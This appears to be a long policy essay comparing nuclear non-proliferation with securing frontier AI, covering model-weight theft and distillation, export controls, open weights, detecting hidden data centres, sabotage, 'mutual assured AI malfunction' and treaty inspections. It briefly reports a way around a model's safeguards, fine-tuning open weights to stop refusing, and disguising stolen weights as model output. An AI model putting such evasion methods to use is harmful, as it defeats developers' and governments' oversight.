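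In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy most of the evidence in the Tinner case. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, put it at about 500 gigabytes, in 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. Switzerland's president said the aim was to keep the plans from terrorists. A diplomat quoted by Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, replied that a country able to protect so many secret bank accounts "can guard a few CDs". The diplomat suspected that the government wanted to hide the Tinner family's work for Western intelligence.

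A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), judged the destruction of the plans disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about them for sixteen months without any serious security alert. The United States had also suggested handing the plans to a recognised nuclear power, with guaranteed access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet never considered this.

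The destruction was also incomplete. At the end of 2008 federal prosecutors found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. When ministers planned to shred some of these copies, police acting for a court raided the federal criminal police and seized a safe containing the key to the documents, DW reported. The prosecutors eventually received versions with filler text in place of the sensitive passages. Officials destroyed the copies in 2013 while IAEA staff watched.

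Nobody had a list of the copies outside Switzerland. Crail cites reports that the design was also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received it, and in 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners might still have secret designs. Copying a file, unlike removing uranium, leaves no shortfall to notice. The Swiss government overlooked copies in its own offices despite having full legal power over the drives, so it had little hope of finding any in Dubai or Tehran.

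### What drawings leave out

A stolen warhead design is of limited use, because building the weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, gives several examples. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, it gave the new lab all the written knowledge of the first. Livermore's first two tests still failed, and one did not knock down the tower holding the device. Even with stolen American plans, Soviet scientists needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project took.

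Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

Someone who steals a model faces much less delay. Dennis describes how laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA, until manufacturers built the technique into a machine that people with ordinary training could use. Similarly, developers need experience to choose a model's training data and rescue a failing run, but the weights contain the results of that experience. A thief who also has the code that runs the model needs only engineers who can operate a cluster of servers, as many companies already do to run open-weight models.

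Tacit knowledge still protects against some uses of a stolen model. A terrorist who gets instructions for making a pathogen still has to carry them out in a laboratory, and a rival company that wants to build the next model needs researchers as well as weights. Stolen weights also lose their value to such a company quickly, because open-weight models are so close behind that the theft might gain it only a few months' lead over somebody who waited and downloaded a model for free.

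### Keeping a terabyte inside the building

Since nobody can reliably recover a copied model, the developer has to prevent the copying. The size of the file helps, because large files take longer to transfer. One terabyte, about the size of a leading open model, takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A company that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding its weights therefore gives its security staff much longer to notice a theft.

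The limit is harder to set for a popular model, because the servers must also send out its answers. If 10,000 people are using a model at once and each receives 200 characters a second, the servers send out 16 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers could copy them all at that rate in less than six days. Storing each number less precisely could also halve the size of the file, with some loss of quality. The limit works best for a model that only a few employees use, which may include a company's most capable model before its release.

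A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a model's weights out on a pocket-sized drive. The company also needs access controls, which decide who can enter the server rooms and which people and programs can read the weights. Most researchers need to run a model but have no reason to copy it, so the company can give them a connection that lets them run it but blocks copying. It can also require two people to approve any transfer of the weights.

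Rules like these did not keep Khan away from top-secret files in Amsterdam, so companies also screen employees and watch for unusual behaviour, such as a researcher opening files unrelated to their work. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "ideological leaks" by employees who sincerely believe that everyone should have the model, so screening for debts or foreign ties is not enough.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

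In 2024 RAND published a five-level scale by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for security against the theft of AI models. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 the most important operations of the world's best state hackers. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

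A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies at about level 3. That would leave them vulnerable to a determined intelligence agency, the attacker most likely to want a frontier model and to have the chips to exploit it. Level 5 is still largely a plan, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates from May 2026.

Every company policy studied in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) promises stronger security as models become more dangerous. But the promises can be loose. Another newsletter article, *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, objects that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only "recommends" a security level for each stage of capability and gives outsiders no way to check. DeepMind recommends about level 4 once AI systems do AI research with almost no human help.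 By then a stolen copy could help the thief build its successor, which would remove much of the protection that tacit knowledge now gives.

### Thefts and break-ins

The best-documented recent theft is of trade secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while setting up a company in China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI.

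In a third case, in April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that this happened on the day Anthropic launched the model for a limited group of users. Intruders who can only send questions to a model lose access when the company closes the account, whereas a thief with the weights can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.

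None of these cases involved copied weights, but earlier leaks show how quickly weights can spread. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came from people who had permission to hold the weights.

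Hackers can also misuse a model without stealing it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets.

### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities through its answers. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the replies and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies do this lawfully with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copy does not contain the original's weights. The copier still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but can skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, especially for programming and long chains of reasoning.

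In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange ran to 1,000 words, the total would be roughly 100 gigabytes of text, a tenth the size of a one-terabyte weights file. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this, because the company sells the answers.

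The methods resemble those of nuclear procurement networks. Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, and it says the buyers got around this by using resellers, which ran large networks of accounts and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller could open another. After Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

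OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek responded indirectly that September, in a Nature paper on its R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible because such text is common online, and it makes copying hard to prove from the finished model alone. Anthropic's account records are better evidence that somebody was collecting answers systematically. But they don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

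A developer can make distillation more expensive by checking customers' identities, limiting each account's queries, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers. A seller of pressure gauges could refuse one order in a hundred, but an AI company that serves millions of people a day has to detect copying from patterns across many accounts. Companies would detect it more easily if they shared those patterns with each other, as nuclear suppliers share their refusals.

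The law is unsettled. Copying of this kind usually breaks the developer's terms of service, which is a civil matter. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP put distillation in a chapter on what China "must steal", but conceded that existing law does not clearly cover everything in the chapter. It asked Congress to direct BIS and the Justice Department to treat the extraction of models as industrial espionage, with penalties severe enough to deter it. A Chinese company with no staff or money in the United States could ignore an indictment, much as Karl Lee did, but would have more to fear from losing its licensed chips or rented data centres.

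### Export controls on models

The United States first tried to control weights directly in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It exempted open-weight models and closed models no more powerful than the best open model. GPT-5 would have fallen below the compute threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

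Even if the rule had been enforced, it would have worked mainly on companies that wanted to obey it. It would have told American developers which foreign data centres could hold their weights, which would have kept the weights out of places with poor security. It would have done little to stop spies, who do not apply for licences.

In June 2026 the government went further when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of the same model with different safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law can treat giving a foreigner controlled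 technology as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic had described the problem as narrow. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the government withdrew the controls on 30 June after reviewing the risk of diversion. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 gradually. It also said that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations and that it was working with the government on wider access.

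The episode showed that a government can halt the use of a closed model within hours, which no nuclear supplier could do with a centrifuge it had already delivered. But nationality was a poor test of risk. A British hospital lost access along with a Chinese intelligence agency, and an American criminal would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. RUSI warns that such cut-offs encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, many of them Chinese.

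### Can methods be kept secret?

A rival that can't steal a model may still steal the ideas behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five security levels to these ideas and found them harder to protect than weights. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in code, messages, documents and researchers' heads, and a conversation in a bar may be enough to pass one on. The study lists 44 ways an idea could leak. Experts rated spies and careless employees as a serious threat at every level.

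The study's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know the whole method. Ordinary good practice is enough for the first two levels, but the top two might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would slow research, because people who cannot discuss their work find mistakes more slowly. The measures could also drive away foreign scientists, on whom American laboratories depend.

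A government could go further and classify the research, or make researchers submit papers for review before publication. This would have some effect on the most expensive discoveries, which need tests at a scale that only a few companies can afford, but much less on cheap ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is about one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such machine.

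Scher's proposal is part of an international halt to the most advanced AI, so it assumes China would impose the same limits. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. If the United States alone classified its research, Chinese laboratories would keep working and American ones would lose the benefit of papers that Chinese researchers now publish. Secrecy also achieved little with centrifuges, because Zippe's reports were already public.

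### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in many countries download them within hours, and no customs service or court can recall them. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't cut off a user, fix flaws in other people's copies or see what they are using the model for. A government can therefore intervene only before the weights are published.

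The argument for restricting publication is that it cannot be undone. The owner of a closed model can switch it off if it turns out to be better at designing pathogens than its tests suggested, but a published model remains available to any group that wants it, including those with no hope of stealing weights or smuggling chips. RUSI finds that some open-weight models are approaching the leading models in tests of hacking ability, though closed models are still better at the hardest work of exploiting software flaws.

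Open weights also have large benefits. Hospitals and governments can run them without sending private data to a foreign company, and safety researchers can examine them far more closely than they can closed models. A country that relies on them cannot lose access overnight the way Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

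An American ban on publishing model weights would not cover Chinese models such as Qwen, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It would therefore do little to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists, and it would push more countries towards Chinese suppliers. A ban would make more sense if China adopted it too. Beijing has some reason to consider one, because it cannot control who downloads a Chinese model any better than Washington can. But Chinese companies would be reluctant to give up the foreign users that open models bring them.

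Developers have narrower options. They can test a model for specific dangers and delay publishing it if they find any, which would lengthen Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time available to prepare defences. They can also leave material such as detailed work on engineering viruses out of the training data, so that anyone who downloads the model would have to supply that knowledge themselves. Filtering the data works better for biology than for hacking, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it.

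## Could a hidden training effort be found and halted?

A government has its best chance of stopping a dangerous model during training, because the finished file is easy to copy. But the government first has to find the data centre. Intelligence agencies that have spent decades looking for secret nuclear plants have often found it easier to spot a building than to work out what it was for.

### How secret nuclear sites came to light

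Iraq's enrichment programme was the worst failure of detection. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without learning about the secret work in other buildings there. Besides centrifuges, Iraq was developing large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Western intelligence agencies missed the machines, which a defector described after the war. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying away parts of the machines, and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

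An exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the Natanz site at a press conference in August 2002. It is still unclear how the group learned about it, and an intelligence agency may have passed on the information. The exiles thought Natanz was for making reactor fuel. That December, Albright's institute in Washington concluded from satellite photographs that it was an enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors confirmed this two months later.

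American, British and French intelligence agencies discovered Iran's next enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. The three governments announced it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, apparently because it had learned of the discovery.

Israeli intelligence identified Syria's reactor in 2007, when it obtained photographs from inside a building in the country's eastern desert. The photographs showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. American satellites had already photographed the building, but its plain walls and roof hid the reactor.

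In Iraq and Syria, and perhaps at Natanz, analysts needed a human source or a leaked photograph to know what they were looking for. They also had time to act on what they learned about Iran. Natanz was still under construction in 2002, and Fordow did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after its existence was announced.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

AI data centres give off far more heat for their size than centrifuge plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could detect data centres of different sizes. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about thirty times as much as a typical centrifuge plant. Removing the heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building.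 In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

Smaller sites are much less conspicuous. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The best public test comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100s or more, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on Clymer's study alone. Four small sites are too few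 to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those researchers publish.

Spotting a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner is doing there. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount. An intelligence agency could investigate that many one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s.

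Electricity records can help reveal a hidden data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. The electricity company also has to share its records, which it is unlikely to do if its own government is running the project. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

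Investigators can also start from the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

This limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips is a hundred times the number that satellites can reliably find in one place. It also holds only if chips with known owners are not hidden. Epoch AI had confirmed the location of data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large ones. A government could secretly move its own companies' chips into a hidden cluster while they were still counted as traced.

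Satellites can easily detect the enormous data centres where companies train leading models, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites can "easily" detect undeclared data centres too, but a state could disguise or suppress many of the outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

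An agency looking for a hidden data centre would probably depend on informants, as agencies looking for Iraq's nuclear programme did. A large project needs builders, electricians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer permits and sales records.

### How long a hidden run would take

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, assuming all the chips work together equally well.

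| H100s | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Each of these run sizes is the limit in at least one proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor anything above 10²². Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would ban it above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

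Satellites could help enforce the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site small enough to avoid satellite detection would need at least eight years to exceed the limit, and exceeding it in one year would take about 80,000 H100s. But 10²⁷ FLOP is about fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, so the limit would allow models well beyond those of 2025.

The limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the limit in a month, and from the air its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's, so inspectors would have to rely on informants and on records of where the chips went. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient, and look for still smaller sites.

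Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, whatever it is doing. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters starting at 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is about the full speed of 10,000 H100s. Satellites can reliably find clusters of about that size, but the licensing rule would begin at 100 H100s.

Training runs this short leave a government little time to respond. If it discovered a site of 10,000 H100s on the first day of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, it would have four weeks to confirm what was happening and decide what to do. Other governments announced the existence of Fordow more than two years before it first enriched uranium. They could have similar warning of a data centre if they noticed its construction or noticed somebody collecting the chips.

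### Sabotage and air strikes before 2025

If the host government cooperates, police can search the building and cut off the power. Other governments are more likely to consider sabotage or bombing if the host runs or protects the project.

Saboteurs can tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. In 2006 about fifty centrifuges at Natanz broke when their power supplies failed, and the head of Iran's nuclear agency later said somebody had tampered with the imported equipment. The direct loss was small, but a buyer who discovers such tampering has to test every later import or do without it.

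Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. In 2012 the New York Times reported internal American estimates that the attack had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years. The real delay was probably shorter, because officials had an interest in a high estimate and Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

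Air strikes have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no firm plan for a bomb before the raid and started a determined secret programme after it. That programme produced the enrichment machines that inspectors found ten years later. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in September 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help, whereas Iraq had its own engineers and could buy equipment in Europe.

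### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate by about six months, to between nine months and a year, as Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported in May 2026.

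The estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a new war, which suggests that Iran had repaired little of the earlier damage. It is weak evidence about what bombing can achieve, because most of the American attacks in that war were on conventional military targets. Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which may have set Iran back further than the estimates show. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

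The bombing does not seem to have destroyed the enriched uranium. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs with further enrichment. Iran keeps most of it in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Albright's institute thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may still be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, but inspectors have been unable to check.

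An attack on a data centre could run into the same problem, because model weights are even easier to move than cylinders. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a project that lost its building could resume from the last copy if it had enough chips elsewhere. The attack would still destroy the chips, and a country that can't make or easily buy more might face a longer delay than Iran did.

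The strikes also left inspectors knowing less. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. As of November 2026 the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. It had also failed to carry out a 2025 agreement on renewed cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. PBS reported that in February 2026 the agency could see activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without access.

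It is harder to tell whether the attacks made Iran more determined to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped designing a warhead in 2003, though Israel disputes this. In July 2026 American analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Two months later, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for a weapon might be growing. But the United States and Iran were negotiating again by 9 November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Iran has a stronger reason to want a bomb than it had before June 2025, but there is no public evidence that it has decided to build one.

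### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues have a theory of how sabotage might work between great powers, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that any major power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming superiority, or risk losing control of an AI system in the attempt. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They think this is already the default situation and doesn't need a treaty.

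They arrange the possible actions on a ladder from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missiles to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that a government could not protect its project by burying it, because building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. This argument applies to the world's largest data centres. A site of 10,000 chips would be much easier to bury, and Iran has put an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

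Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula for how large a prize would have to be to justify a first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here V* is the value of the prize, I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from nuclear war, and π is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can fire back. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. The prize has to be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. Each side can therefore deter the other by ensuring that some of its weapons would survive.

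The paper argues that an AI race has no such brake, because the winner would dominate every field and the loser could not retaliate. That may overstate the winner's position, since a loser with nuclear missiles could still retaliate until the winner had turned its better AI into a working defence, which could take years. But if the paper is right about the end of the race, MAIM can work only while the rival's model is still in training, so each side must notice the other's project in time to stop it.

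*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. The evidence on data centres suggests that governments can see the largest projects but may miss smaller ones. Espionage could fill some of the gap, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that most AI companies are easy to spy on. The experience in Iran is less encouraging, because bombing the known sites made it harder for outsiders to see what remained.

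Critics worry most about escalation, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when their sites were attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

They reply that governments can limit the danger by agreeing in advance what each step on the ladder means, preferring cyberattacks to missiles, and building data centres far from cities. The first two measures partly conflict. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a victim may mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary fault. This avoids a crisis, but the victim doesn't know it has been warned.

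*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that escalation is a serious drawback of MAIM but points out that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war. It adds that MAIM works only if governments share certain beliefs, above all that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. A leader who thought the other side was bluffing would not slow down.

MAIM also lacks a clear line that a project must not cross. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, though governments still disagree about which level justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about projects in which AI systems do AI research without human help, because progress could then become very fast. An outsider can't tell from the size of a building whether this is happening inside, and the same data centre may also serve ordinary customers. Under MAIM, a project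 is at risk as soon as any rival considers it unacceptable, so its owner may not know where the limit is until a rival attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of attack gives governments a reason to accept inspections that would show which data centres only serve customers. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, examining the code on site and reporting only whether the project broke the rules. No foreign inspector would then learn the company's secrets. They call the idea speculative. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the system.

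Dispersed computing is a harder problem for MAIM. If a developer could train a model across a hundred small sites, a rival would have to find and disable most of them. Splitting the work slows it down, because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between buildings are slower than those inside them. But developers are finding methods that need less communication, and each advance in efficiency reduces the number of chips required. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will still work when training is less centralised. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that the standoff will be temporary, but argues that the extra time could help researchers make advanced AI safer.

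MAIM is most plausible for a few enormous projects in the United States and China over the next several years. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on it to stop pariah states or terrorist groups.

### Agreed inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret if neither could check compliance. Scher and colleagues try to provide such checks. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, until researchers knew how to control such systems.

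Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need almost five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips so they could tell whether the owner was running an existing model or training a new one. Governments would also restrict research that could make dangerous training cheaper. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to check through interviews and informants.

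The countries would have to find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data and tips from insiders. The countries could also demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites the other side had not declared. These would address the IAEA's weakness in Iraq before 1991, when it inspected only declared sites, but inspectors would still have to work out which of thousands of ordinary-looking buildings to visit.

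Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI, including this one, and found that they paid more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones. They consider monitoring easier, because inspectors can have a building's power cut off if they are unsure what its chips are doing. New chips are also fairly easy to track. Hidden chips are the most likely reason for an agreement to fail as its limits are lowered. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after somebody broke the rules.

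Scher and colleagues admit that neither government currently wants such an agreement. It would require the United States to give up its lead in AI, impose costs on industry and might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They therefore suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust and openness. Even a limited exchange of inspectors would give each side better information than satellites can, making both sides less likely to attack a harmless data centre by mistake.

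A country could also accept inspection and later throw the inspectors out. If it had 100,000 H100s in monitored buildings, it could then repeat GPT-5's training in 19 days. Scher and colleagues point out that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments got rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares that option with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their warships. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and rely on quick enforcement instead.

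The other members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end by acting to disrupt the project. Sanctions usually take years to have any effect, so only disruption would be fast enough to stop a 19-day training run. The members would have to decide beforehand who would carry it out and what would trigger it. They would have more information than outsiders had about Iran's new plant at Isfahan, because they would at least know where the chips were and when the inspectors had left.
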